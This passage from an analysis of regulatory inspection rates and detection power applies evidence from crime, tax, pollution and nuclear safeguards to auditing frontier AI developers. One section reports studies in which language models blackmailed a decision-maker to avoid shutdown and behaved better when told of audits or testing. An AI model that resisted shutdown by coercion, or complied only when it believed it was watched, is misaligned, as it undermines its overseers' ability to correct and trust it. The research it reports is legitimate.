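A firm caught by an inspector may also change the violation instead of ending it. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models this as a repeated game. A regulator commits to a detection technology, and a firm chooses whether to engage in harmful conduct. If the regulator detects and sanctions the conduct, the firm can pay to redesign it, and the regulator must then detect the modified version from scratch.

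Because sanctions have an upper limit, the game can settle into any of three patterns:

- Under full compliance, the firm never starts the harmful conduct.
- Under harm until recognition, it starts, and stops for good once the regulator catches it.
- Under persistent redesign, it pays each sanction, alters the conduct and continues.

Jin and colleagues show that monitoring with AI can move a firm from "persistent redesign" to "harm until recognition", but only if the regulator's investment passes a threshold. Below the threshold, more monitoring may produce more cases without reducing total harm.

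A simplified example with invented figures shows why. A firm earns $1 million a month from a hidden practice. Each time the regulator catches it, the firm pays a $2 million fine and can spend $3 million on a redesign. The redesign is worthwhile if the new version will survive for more than five months, long enough to cover its own cost and the next fine. If the regulator takes 12 months to catch each version, it handles one case a year and the practice never stops. Cutting the detection time to six months doubles the caseload to two a year, but the firm still continues. A further cut of only two months, to four, makes the firm give up after the first case.

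Even then the public has suffered four months of harm, because in this model passing the threshold only gets the firm to stop the harm once it is recognized. That may be tolerable for a misleading sales practice, but it is much less so for an AI model that helps with cyberattacks, where the first version could do the damage.

The firm can also use AI. If its own tools cut the cost of a redesign from $3 million to $1 million, a new version has to survive only three months, and a regulator that needs four months is below the threshold again. Jin and colleagues likewise find in their model that cheaper redesign raises the investment the regulator needs. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* applies a related framework to competition law, where a company may rework an algorithm that keeps prices high after an agency objects to the previous one. It distinguishes detection from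 recognition, which it defines as how quickly an agency learns to identify new patterns of conduct, and warns that slow recognition leads to an arms race.

Limited capacity for human review can also reduce the benefit of automated monitoring. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 activity logs, 20 of which hide a violation, and staff can review 50 flagged logs. If the tool flags 80 percent of the bad logs and 10 percent of the good ones, it produces 114 flags, and a random 50 of them contain about seven violations. A more sensitive setting that flags 95 percent of the bad logs and 20 percent of the good ones produces 215 flags, and staff then find only four or five violations. If the tool instead flags 80 percent of the bad logs but only 3 percent of the good ones, it produces about 45 flags, so staff can review them all and find all 16 flagged violations. Jin and colleagues conclude that when review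 capacity is the limiting factor, the false-positive rate matters as much as the intensity of detection.

Frontier developers are well placed to adapt in this way because they write many of their own tests, control most of the logs, and can change a model faster than an agency can open a case. Still, the paper only models how congestion could arise and does not estimate where the threshold lies for any real regulator.

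### Arrest rates and the search for a tipping point

Charles Tittle and Alan Rowe's *Certainty of Arrest and Crime Rates* (1974) compared Florida cities and counties by clearance rate, the share of known offences that police solve by making an arrest. Places with higher clearance rates had less crime, but only where police cleared at least 30 percent of offences. Tittle and Rowe called this threshold pattern a tipping effect.

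A clearance rate is closer to p, the chance of detecting each offence, than to r, the inspection rate. With a detection power of 0.6, a p of 30 percent would take an inspection rate of 50 percent. The Florida figure is therefore the wrong quantity to use as a minimum inspection rate.

In the Florida comparison, it is also hard to separate deterrence from differences in how crimes are recorded. Suppose two towns each have 1,000 burglaries and 300 arrests, but one records every burglary and reports a clearance rate of 30 percent, while the other records only 600 and reports 50 percent. The second town seems to have less crime and more certain arrest, although burglars face the same risk in both. Crime can also affect the clearance rate, because a rise in crime that overloads the police (Kleiman's swamping) leads to fewer arrests per offence. Higher crime would then go with lower clearance rates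 even if criminals ignored the risk of arrest.

Bailey, in *Certainty of Arrest and Crime Rates for Major Felonies*, judged that Tittle and Rowe's analysis had serious theoretical and methodological limitations. He examined seven felonies in Florida separately and found general support for deterrence, but the effect of arrest differed between offences. *Deterrence and the tipping effect* found a single critical level in Virginia, at a relatively low certainty of punishment. If there is a critical level in such data, it appears to vary by place and offence.

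Following the same places over time controls for some of the lasting differences between them. Greenberg, Kessler and Logan (1979) followed a sample of US cities from 1964 to 1970, found no meaningful relationship between arrest rates and crime rates, and concluded that this ruled out any appreciable deterrent effect. Chamlin (1991), in *Longitudinal analysis of the arrest-crime relationship*, also examined the tipping question using data over time. *Disentangling the Crime-arrest Relationship*, a later study of property crime in Cincinnati, found no association over its full period and reports that most earlier longitudinal studies had found none either.

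Detection does deter. Durlauf and Nagin see very substantial evidence that the certainty of punishment has a large deterrent effect, and cite studies in which a greater police presence is consistently associated with less crime. Potential offenders can see a patrol car, but few of them know the local clearance rate.

*Re-examining the Functional Form of the Certainty Effect in Deterrence Theory* (2012), by Thomas Loughran, Greg Pogarsky and co-authors, avoided the problems of official statistics by using interviews with more than 1,000 adolescents who had committed serious offences in Philadelphia and Phoenix. The adolescents estimated their chance of being caught and reported their own offending. Perceived risk made little difference until it reached roughly 30 to 40 percent, and its effect grew steeper near the top of the scale. This is the best direct evidence for a threshold effect in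 individuals. But it depends on self-reports, and an adolescent who has offended often without arrest may have lowered his estimate for that reason. The adolescents are also very different from the people in a company's legal department.

### High compliance at low inspection rates

David Weil's *If OSHA Is So Bad, Why Is Compliance So Good?* (1996) suggests that even a low inspection rate can improve compliance. Weil studied custom woodworking plants in the United States, where the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) required guards on dangerous machines. Inspections were infrequent and fines small, yet many plants already complied, and those that OSHA inspected improved substantially.

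The improvement after a visit reflects both correction and fear of another visit. The high compliance beforehand is harder to explain, since insurers, unions, customers and the owner's own wish to avoid injuries may all have contributed. A machine guard is also fairly cheap, so g may have been small enough for even a tiny expected penalty to outweigh it. That fits a curve that rises early, but the same reasoning would not apply to a safeguard that caused months of delay.

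For *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (2023), Marcelo Bergolo and co-authors tested how firms in Uruguay respond to stated audit probabilities. They worked with the tax authority to send letters to more than 20,000 small and medium-sized firms. Some firms received a general letter about taxes, while others received one that also gave the probability of an audit and the size of the penalty. These figures came from random samples of similar firms, so the stated probability varied by chance. Adding the audit information raised tax payments by about 6 percent, but firms told of a higher probability did not pay noticeably more than those told of a lower one.

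A separate set of letters told firms that they were in a group with either a 25 percent or a 50 percent chance of being audited the following year. Doubling the stated chance made no statistically detectable difference to compliance. If firms had made the break-even calculation, some that evaded at 25 percent should have stopped at 50. Bergolo and his colleagues compare audits to scarecrows, which frighten birds without giving them an accurate idea of the danger.

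The result suggests that having a credible audit programme can matter more than its precise rate. The result may also depend on who reads the letter, since the owner of a small shop probably has no model of audit risk to update, whereas a frontier developer can pay someone to build one. Because the firms already believed that audits were much more common than they were, a letter stating the true rate could have reassured some of them. A regulator that publishes a low rate also risks reassuring firms that had overestimated it.

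### What happened when regulators changed the rate

Regulators tend to inspect firms that comply less more often, so simply comparing compliance between firms inspected at different rates can make inspections look useless or even harmful. Assigning inspection rates at random solves this problem, and the largest randomly assigned change in an audit rate comes from a study of village road projects in Indonesia.

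Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) covered more than 600 villages that were about to build a road with public money. The usual chance of a government audit was about 4 percent. Before work began, officials told a randomly chosen group of villages that auditors would certainly come and report their findings at a public meeting. After construction, engineers dug samples from every road, estimated the cost of materials and labour, and compared it with what the village claimed to have spent. In villages with the usual audit rate, about 28 percent of the spending was missing. Making an audit certain cut this by about 8 percentage points.

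Most of the missing money therefore stayed missing even at an inspection rate of 100 percent. The auditors checked paperwork as well as roads, and their findings did not reliably lead to punishment, so p and F could both remain low. Village officials also hired more of their own relatives for the work, which suggests that some switched to a form of favouritism the audits did not catch. The experiment compared only inspection rates of 4 and 100 percent, so it cannot show whether the benefit would have come gradually or all at once as the rate rose.

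*Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, by Yves Zamboni and Stephan Litschig, reports an experiment in Brazil that found a larger response to a smaller increase in audit risk. The federal audit agency told 120 randomly chosen municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised their audit risk from about 5 percent to 25 percent. The share of local purchasing procedures with irregularities fell by about 15 percentage points, and all of the decline was in irregularities that involved mismanagement or corruption.

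This is a strong response, and the audit risk stayed below the 30 percent at which Tittle and Rowe saw arrests begin to reduce crime. But the same increase in risk had no measurable effect on the quality of basic health care or on compliance with the rules of a cash-transfer programme. The municipalities and the announcement were the same in each case, so the difference must come from the duties. Falsifying a tender is deliberate, and a mayor can stop ordering it, but a clinic that gives poor care may lack the staff to improve, however likely an audit is. Frontier developers have duties of both kinds. Fear of an audit could quickly stop a company from reporting a test it never ran, but it would not produce a reliable test for a danger that nobody knows how to measure.

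More frequent inspections raised compliance with pollution standards only marginally in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, and average emissions did not fall significantly. Esther Duflo and co-authors, in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), worked with the pollution regulator to raise the inspection frequency at randomly chosen factories to the prescribed minimum. These factories received more than twice as many inspections as the others, and the regulator cited them for violations more than twice as often. Makofske (2024), summarising the experiment in *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, points out that the factories' owners noticed the extra scrutiny.

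Weak penalties seem to be the reason. The regulator reserved costly sanctions for extreme polluters, whom it was already fairly good at finding through inspections it chose itself. The additional visits turned up many ordinary violations that led to little more than a letter. In the break-even formula, r doubled while F stayed near zero for most plants. The Gujarat result is therefore a reason to be wary of adding auditors where penalties are weak, but it is little evidence of what the extra inspections would have done if ordinary violations had been heavily penalized.

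Makofske's own study examines a fall in detection. Health inspectors in Maricopa County, Arizona, normally make two to four unannounced visits to kitchens a year. From May 2020, because of the pandemic, they inspected hospitals, nursing homes and similar places by prearranged video call. Makofske compared 619 of these establishments with 13,660 that were still inspected in person.

He first separated concealment from deterrence. Five kinds of violation, such as food held at the wrong temperature, can be detected with a thermometer or test strip equally well in person or by video. Video inspections nevertheless found 53 percent fewer of them, relative to the average before the change. Nearly all of this drop appeared at the first video call, and it disappeared once unannounced visits resumed. Kitchens had apparently corrected these violations just before the call and let them recur afterwards.

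To measure deterrence, he looked at the first unannounced visit after the video period. The county had not publicly announced the return to in-person visits, so many kitchens were presumably still behaving as if they would get notice. Compared with inspections before the video period, video inspections found 39 percent fewer violations of all kinds, but the first in-person visit found 25 percent more. The increase is 14.5 percent if a minor violation counts as a quarter of a serious one, so much of it came from minor violations. By the second in-person visit, the weighted count was close to its old level.

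Inspectors who returned after several video calls may have searched harder than usual, which would exaggerate the increase. Even so, the study isolates deterrence unusually well, because the real chance of detection on the first visit had returned to normal while operators' expectations had not. The extra violations were concentrated among kitchens with poor records. Kitchens in the higher risk classes with serious violations in 2018 did 31 to 46 percent worse, depending on the cut-off for a serious violation, while those with no violations that year hardly changed. Some parties comply for reasons unrelated to inspection, so their compliance does not change with the inspection rate.

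### Perceived rates and deterrence that lingers

The Arizona kitchens responded to the inspections they expected. *Deterrence*, an early theoretical article, proposed treating deterrence as a way of transmitting information about risk, and noted that little was known about how perceived risk relates to actual risk. Tyler (2025), a social psychologist, describes people as responding to how likely they think they are to be caught and punished, a perception that comes partly from their own experience of sanctions. Kleiman adds that potential offenders may not notice even a substantial change in enforcement, so an authority has to communicate it.

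For frontier developers, the actual and perceived inspection rates could differ within an audit. Everyone will know that Illinois requires one audit a year, but a developer will find it much harder to tell what share of its test files the auditor intends to open, or how many training runs the auditor will check against the computing records. If staff assume that the auditor reads everything, sampling 20 percent of the files could deter as well as reading them all, at least until they learn over a few audits what the auditor usually skips. An unannounced increase from 20 to 60 percent will add no deterrence at first, though it will catch more violations. The perceived rate also differs between people in the same firm, since the lawyers who negotiate an audit's scope seldom decide whether to skip a test.

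Punishing one firm can change the inspection rate that other firms perceive. Dilmé and Garrett (2015), in *Residual Deterrence*, collect examples of residual deterrence, a reduction in offending that continues after a period of active enforcement. Bread manufacturers lowered their mark-ups after the US Department of Justice prosecuted price fixing in their region. Fining one paper mill for breaking water-pollution standards reduced violations by other firms in the same state over the following year. The effects of police crackdowns, especially on drink-driving, have outlasted the crackdowns.

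Dilmé and Garrett attribute the pattern to the cost of moving inspectors between tasks. A regulator that has just convicted a firm has staff who know the industry, and reassigning them is expensive. Firms therefore expect the regulator to stay for a while, and they commit fewer violations. When no further convictions follow, they gradually conclude the inspectors have probably left. In the model, residual deterrence lasts longer when switching is more expensive and disappears as the switching cost approaches zero.

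Suppose, as a much simplified example, that firms know inspectors are present when a conviction occurs and expect a one-in-five chance each quarter that the inspectors will leave for good. Firms would then put the chance that inspectors are still there at 80 percent after one quarter, 51 percent after three and 41 percent after four. A firm that needs at least a 50 percent risk to deter it would comply for three quarters and then start violating again. The same conviction would deter a firm with a lower break-even rate for longer, and one with a much higher rate hardly at all.

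The frontier industry is so small that every developer would hear about a conviction at any of the others and learn the size of the penalty. If the first case under a state law ended in a $1 million fine, the other developers might raise their estimate of p but lower their estimate of F, and the second change could outweigh the first. A regulator should therefore be careful about starting with a weak case.

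### Stated audit probabilities and language models

*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* (2026) measured how language models responded to different stated audit probabilities. It used scenarios similar to those in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which placed models in fictional companies as autonomous assistants. Some of the models in that earlier study blackmailed a decision-maker to avoid being shut down. The 2026 study tested Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek's R1, adding an audit probability of 0, 5, 10, 50 or 95 percent to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before it starts work.

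Harmful behaviour became less frequent as the stated probability rose, falling by 18 to 49 percentage points. The models' written reasoning also referred to the probability more often. Warnings that the misconduct would harm others, such as through layoffs on the engineering team or the deactivation of other copies of the model, had no consistent effect.

An instruction that mentions audits may reduce blackmail by suggesting that the scenario is a test. Anthropic had already found that its model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in testing. The 2026 study therefore included a condition that openly called the scenario an evaluation. Sonnet 4's rate of harmful behaviour fell to about the level it reached under high-probability monitoring, R1's fell part of the way to that level, and Opus 4's barely changed. For Sonnet 4 in particular, much of the apparent deterrence could be a reaction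 to being tested, though this explanation fits Opus 4 less well.

Wang and colleagues audited a model's answers during training without ever telling it the audit probability. This experiment did nearly the reverse, since the models read a probability but no audit took place. The models had no money to lose and could not find out whether the threat was real, so the results cannot be used to estimate a company's response curve. The results may help a developer decide what to tell its own AI systems about monitoring, but they are limited even for that purpose, because the three models date from 2025 and blackmail is only one kind of misconduct. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe other kinds in more recent systems, including sabotaged code and help with fraud.

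### Choosing a rate without local data

This evidence does not show a general threshold. Arrests in Florida seemed to matter above 30 percent, while the Virginia study put the tipping level relatively low. Brazilian municipalities responded strongly between 5 and 25 percent. Uruguayan firms did not visibly distinguish between 25 and 50 percent, a range that includes the level at which the adolescents in Loughran's study began to respond. These figures measure different things, so they do not strictly contradict one another. Gains, penalties and detection power also differ between violations, so we have no reason to expect a common threshold.

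Compliance with a particular rule could still jump at some threshold inspection rate. The mechanisms are plausible, and compliance could change abruptly when a handful of similar firms face one overstretched regulator. With only five or seven developers, measured compliance would rise in steps even if the theoretical curve were smooth, because each company that changes its conduct moves the compliance rate by 14 to 20 percentage points.

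A regulator without its own data therefore has to choose which mistake to risk. If it assumes that compliance rises in proportion to the inspection rate, but compliance actually rises only past a threshold, it may pay for years of inspections that deter nobody and leave a dangerous model untested. If it assumes a threshold but compliance rises earlier, it pays for more inspectors than it needed. For frontier AI, the second mistake is much cheaper. In the running example, suppose the regulator knows only that skipping a test is worth between $1 million and $5 million. The break-even rate is then between 10 and 50 percent. At ten files per inspector, a rate of 50 percent takes five inspectors, while the middle of the range takes three. Even at $400,000 a year each, the two extra inspectors cost less than one of the $2 million tests.

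The regulator should therefore base the inspection rate on the largest gain it needs to deter, announce that rate, and not count on any deterrence below the break-even rate. Lower rates will probably deter some violations anyway, as they did among the woodworking plants, but the regulator cannot know how many. Where the calculation gives a rate above 1, as it does for a $20 million violation under the American state fines alone, further inspections can be justified only by the faults they correct and the information they produce. The Gujarat regulator was in roughly this position with its ordinary polluters and remained in it after doubling inspections.

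## Measuring what one inspection detects

The calculations so far have mostly used a detection power of 0.6, meaning that an inspector who opens the file of a skipped test notices the violation six times in ten. A regulator needs a real figure, because the break-even inspection rate doubles when detection power halves. No standard value exists, because some violations are easier to notice than others. An inspector can immediately see that a woodworking machine has no guard, but may read a copied test result without suspecting anything.

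Much of the difference between settings comes down to four questions:

- Does the violation leave a physical trace?
- Does a third party hold a matching record?
- Does the evidence last until the inspector's visit?
- Does the inspector gain by reporting the violation?

The chance of catching a violation also depends on how many items the inspectors examine and how many of those items are bad.

### Sampling and repeated inspection

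Suppose that k of N files are bad and inspectors open n files at random. Any one bad file stays closed with probability 1 − n/N. Treating the bad files as independent, all k of them stay closed with probability (1 − n/N)^k, so the chance of opening at least one is about

1 − (1 − n/N)^k.

If inspectors open 20 of 100 files and five are bad, the formula gives a 67 percent chance that they open at least one bad file. The exact figure, which accounts for inspectors never opening the same file twice, is 68 percent. The table applies the formula to other cases, assuming that inspectors recognise every bad file they open.

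| Bad files among 100 | 5 opened | 20 opened | 50 opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 23% | 67% | 97% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 64% | 99% | nearly 100% |

If inspectors recognise only some of the bad files they open, the share of files opened, n/N, has to be multiplied by the detection power, d. With 20 files opened and five violations, the chance of catching at least one is 67 percent if inspectors recognise every bad file they open, and 47 percent if d is 0.6.

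Suppose a developer has 10,000 activity logs and an auditor reads 300 of them, chosen at random. If 100 logs have been altered, the auditor has a 95 percent chance of reading at least one of them. If only one has been altered, the chance is 3 percent. Finding no altered logs in the sample is therefore good evidence that tampering is not widespread, but almost no evidence that a single important log has not been altered.

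Repeating the inspection helps if the violation continues or recurs. Over m independent cycles, the chance of catching it at least once is

1 − (1 − rd)^m.

With an inspection rate of 0.2 per year and a detection power of 0.6, the chance of having detected a continuing violation reaches 47 percent after five years, 72 percent after ten and 90 percent after about 18.

Independence is a strong assumption here, even when inspectors draw a fresh sample each year. A detection power of 0.6 could mean that an inspector has a 60 percent chance of noticing any violation each time they look at it. It could also mean that inspectors always recognise six kinds of violation out of ten and never recognise the other four, perhaps because they have no way to spot a well-forged result. In that case the chance of detection after ten years is 54 percent instead of 72, and it will never exceed 60 percent. The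 regulator can tell the two cases apart by having someone with a different method re-examine files that the first inspector passed.

### How small a violation to look for

Inspectors have to decide how small a violation they want to catch before they can calculate a sample size. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that governments do not divert material to weapons. Its threshold is a "significant quantity", which its 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* defines as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

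The glossary also lists three common levels for the desired probability of detection: 20, 50 and 90 percent. Rearranging the sampling formula gives the number of items needed to reach a probability P:

n ≈ N × (1 − (1 − P)^(1/k)).

In a store of 200 containers, each with 2 kilograms of plutonium, a thief who empties containers completely would need four of them to get a significant quantity. Inspectors would then have to check 11 containers for a 20 percent chance of finding an empty one, 32 for a 50 percent chance and 88 for a 90 percent chance.

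These are only the probabilities of selecting a defective item. The IAEA distinguishes them from the probability that the measurement identifies the item as defective, and notes that weak measurement can leave the actual probability of detection below the chosen level. If the thief has filled the empty containers with something that passes the measurement half the time, checking 88 containers gives a 63 percent chance of detection instead of 90 percent.

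The thief could instead take 200 grams from each of 40 containers. Checking 12 containers would then give a 92 percent chance of selecting at least one with plutonium missing, but the instrument must also detect a 10 percent shortfall. If it detects such a shortfall one time in ten, the overall chance of detecting the theft is about 21 percent. Inspectors therefore need crude checks on many items to find large shortfalls and precise checks on some to find small ones. The IAEA has sampling plans that split a sample between two or three methods and keep the number of the most precise measurements low.

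The same division of labour would help the regulator with 100 test files. A clerk or a simple program could check that every required file exists and is dated before the release, which would catch missing files but not faked ones. Inspectors would then save their 20 detailed reviews for files that might contain copied or selective results.

Frontier AI has no agreed equivalent of a significant quantity. If a single untested release could do serious harm, k is 1, and even perfect inspectors must open 90 files for a 90 percent chance of finding it. If the regulator is concerned only when developers skip five or more tests in total, 37 files are enough. The choice of k affects the workload more than any plausible improvement in the inspectors' skill, so a law that requires "adequate" sampling without specifying what the sample must be able to detect leaves the main decision to the auditor.

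Detection power also needs to be reported with a false-alarm rate, because an inspector could catch nearly every violation by treating each irregularity as one. The IAEA generally sets the false-alarm probability at a small value such as 1 percent, which limits the number of discrepancies that inspectors must investigate but means that some real losses go undetected.

### Physical traces and the test-ban quota

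Seismographs in other countries can record an underground nuclear explosion, yet the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections a ban on such tests required. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach about monitoring AI, describes their positions in early 1963. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two countries also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

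Seismologists could detect many underground events but could not always tell an explosion from an earthquake. An inspector would have to visit the site to resolve a doubtful case. The value of a visit therefore depended on the number of doubtful cases.

Suppose there were 50 events a year, one of them was a secret test, and any visit to the test site would reveal it. (These numbers are invented.) The table gives the chance of catching the violator if inspectors chose sites at random.

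| | 3 inspections a year | 7 inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| One test among 50 doubtful events | 6% | 14% |
| Three tests among 50 | 17% | 36% |
| One test a year among 50, over five years | 27% | 53% |
| One test among 10 doubtful events | 30% | 70% |

If seismologists could rule out 40 of the 50 events, three inspections would catch a single test more than twice as often as seven inspections would with all 50 events still on the list. Better instruments can therefore help more than a larger quota, provided that they rule out other events without also ruling out the test. Inspectors would also visit the most suspicious sites first, so the real chances of catching a test would have been higher than those calculated here.

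A violator could also try to keep a test off the list through cavity decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic signal. If the signal was too weak to notice, neither three nor seven inspections would find the site. Daley says the technique is real but its practical importance is uncertain, because it depended on geology, construction, containment and any other signs of the work. Opponents of a ban emphasized the assumptions that made cheating easy, while supporters emphasized the difficulty of cheating and what a country would lose if caught.

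Daley concludes that both inspection quotas were political judgments about how much uncertainty each government would accept. That seems right, though the arithmetic would have made them easier to compare. A government that asks for seven inspections should be able to say what size of test it wants to catch, with what probability and over how many years. If it cannot, the other side has reason to suspect that the demand will rise after every concession.

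The inspections that would have settled doubtful cases also gave each government a chance to spy on the other. Daley expects the same difficulty with AI, since records detailed enough to expose a forbidden training run could also reveal how a laboratory works. Detection power therefore depends partly on negotiation, because an inspector who could find a violation with full access may not get that access.

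### Firms that make violations harder to find

The inspected party can also lower d. Heyes (1994), in *Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous*, models a polluter that can spend money on either preventing violations or hiding them. One way to hide them is to build "sanitised areas", parts of a plant that serve no purpose except to look clean. If one of a plant's 20 waste outlets is illegal and an inspector checks four, the chance of finding it is 20 percent. Adding 20 clean dummy outlets cuts the chance to 10 percent.

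Companies can also challenge inspection methods in court. Heyes reports that a large American chemical company funded a long court case against the federal environmental agency's use of aerial photography. He says the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that the agency could use only standard photographic equipment.

In the model, the firm minimises the sum of its compliance spending, its concealment spending and its expected fine. The expected fine depends on r × d × F, and concealment reduces d. A higher inspection rate makes both compliance and concealment more worthwhile.

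Suppose each extra $100,000 spent on concealment halves detection power. If the regulator doubles r from 0.2 to 0.4, the firm in the model spends another $100,000 on concealment. Detection power drops from 0.6 to 0.3, p stays at 0.12, and the firm takes no more care than before. The extra inspection would still improve compliance somewhat if each further $100,000 cut detection power by less than half, and would worsen compliance if it cut detection power by more than half.

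Greater thoroughness has no such drawback in the model, because Heyes assumes that concealment works less well against a thorough inspector. The firm therefore shifts spending from concealment to compliance. This result is theoretical, backed by anecdotes, and depends on Heyes's assumption, which is reasonable for many violations. For example, a summary that hides problems will satisfy an auditor who reads only summaries, but probably not one who re-runs the tests.

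The model is also a reason for caution about early results, because a firm can take more care immediately but needs time to redesign a plant to frustrate inspectors. Compliance may therefore rise when inspections become more frequent, then slip back as the firm gets better at concealment. An AI developer might adapt much faster than a chemical plant operator, since it can change what its software records without building anything.

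### Records held by third parties

An inspector can detect a violation without finding a trace at the violator's premises if someone else holds a record of the same event. Employers tell the tax office what they paid their staff, and banks report interest. If a taxpayer leaves out part of a salary, a computer can find the mismatch without a visit, but there may be no second record of a cash payment to a plumber.

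In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) measured how much this matters in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. Evasion was close to zero on income that third parties reported and substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties report most Danish income, so overall evasion was modest.

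The following year, the researchers arranged for randomly chosen people to receive letters threatening an audit. The letters raised self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties, where there was little evasion to deter. The same taxpayer can therefore report a salary honestly while misreporting income from a side business, so general honesty probably doesn't explain why people rarely evade tax on salaries.

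These results help explain why tax offices collect most of what people owe while auditing few returns. Automatic matching checks every return, so for an understated salary r is close to 1 and d is high, even if officials audit only one return in a hundred. For unreported cash income, p may be little more than the audit rate times the chance that an audit uncovers it. Even a thorough audit will miss some cash payments, so the measured evasion on self-reported income is probably an underestimate.

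An AI auditor can check a developer's claim against the records that others would have if the claim were true. An outside laboratory that ran a test would have its own results and an invoice. A cloud company that rented out the chips would have a record of when they were in use. If a developer tests its own model on its own chips, there may be no outside record, and the auditor then has only the developer's word and its internal logs.

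A matching record from a third party is weaker evidence when the third party also gains from the lie. A small employer and a worker can both save tax by agreeing on cash wages. A cloud company that has invested in a developer, or depends on it for much of its revenue, might be similarly reluctant to report a discrepancy. The Danish evidence comes from routine reports by many employers and banks, whereas a frontier developer might deal with only two or three suppliers.

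### Evidence that lasts until the visit

Unlike a missing container, some evidence of a violation disappears over time. The IAEA accounts for this by defining selection probability, for events such as the misuse of a plant, as the chance that, while evidence of the event persists, inspectors do something capable of detecting it.

Suppose a developer's systems overwrite their logs after 30 days. An auditor who visits on two random days a year has about a 16 percent chance of arriving while the logs of a particular violation still exist. Raising that chance to 90 percent would take about 27 visits a year. If the developer had to keep its logs for a year, one annual audit could cover the whole year. A record-keeping rule can therefore replace dozens of visits, and it probably costs much less.

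Violators may also make a site look compliant just for the inspection. The 2022 glossary mentions borrowing nuclear material from another facility during a visit so that inspectors count it twice. The IAEA responds by inspecting both facilities at the same time or within a short period. Similarly, the Arizona kitchens corrected their food temperatures just before a video call.

Inspectors must also find the evidence early enough to act on it. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA said that the time allowed for detection should roughly match the time a state would need to turn diverted material into weapon components.

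| Material | Estimated time to convert it | Detection goal in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Pure, unused compounds of plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The goals applied until the agency concluded that a state had no undeclared nuclear material or activities, after which they could be longer. For metal, even the strictest goal was three to four times the conversion time, so inspectors could meet it and still be too late to prevent the conversion. The agency could calculate the stated probabilities for its checks on the accounting of nuclear material, but a 90 percent chance of noticing a gap in a declared store does not measure the chance of finding an undeclared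 one.

An AI regulator could base its own timeliness goal on the time between a violation and the harm. If a developer releases a model two weeks after skipping a test, an annual audit may support a fine, but to prevent the release someone has to check the file within those two weeks. Daley similarly notes that discovering a training run after the developer has finished and copied the model provides information but no warning.

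### Auditors' incentives in Gujarat

Detection power also depends on what inspectors record after finding a violation. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must submit a yearly audit from a private firm, which they used to choose and pay themselves. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three consecutive years, and the state could ban auditors who filed false reports. Even so, plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants reported paying about $480 on average, when taking and analysing the required samples would have cost roughly $800 at a typical textile plant.

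Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed these incentives in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. It ran alongside the experiment that doubled government inspections in the same state. Half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers introduced four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
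- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of about $900 in the first year.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20 percent of the readings without warning, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, they paid the most accurate half of the auditors about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

The researchers also had engineers repeat the auditors' readings at some plants still under the old system. Auditors reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings. The auditors were apparently inventing results that would pass without looking too good.

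Across all pollutants, the reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. The published averages allow a rough estimate of detection power. At the unreformed plants, about 44 percent of the engineers' readings broke the standard, but only about 16 percent of the auditors' did, so the auditors reported at most 35 percent of the violations. At the reformed plants, the figures were about 39 and 33 percent, so the auditors reported at most 86 percent.

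In the break-even formula, raising d from 0.35 to 0.86 cuts the required inspection rate by about 60 percent. More audits under the old system would have been a poor substitute for raising d, because an auditor who invents readings to please a client will probably do so again at the next audit.

Better auditors do not seem to explain the change. Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both systems at once reported more pollution under the new rules. The researchers could not separate the effects of the four changes because they introduced most of them together. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy, but there was no randomised comparison for that change alone.

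Plants also reduced their pollution, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for honest reporting. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which were the ones likely to face severe penalties. The share of readings that met the standard rose by less than 3 percentage points, which was within the margin of error. The size of the average effect also depends on a few very dirty unreformed plants. Capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings nearly halves the effect, although the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were real.

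The comparison with frontier AI is closest in Illinois, where the developer will also choose and pay its auditor. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, which removes the crudest pressure, but an auditor may still hope that the developer will hire it again. In Gujarat, a reputation for leniency could win business despite the three-year limit. But an audit firm charging $1 million has a reputation to protect, so it is unlikely to skip the work altogether, as a firm charging $300 might. Nobody yet knows whether the hope of being rehired or the concern for reputation will matter more.

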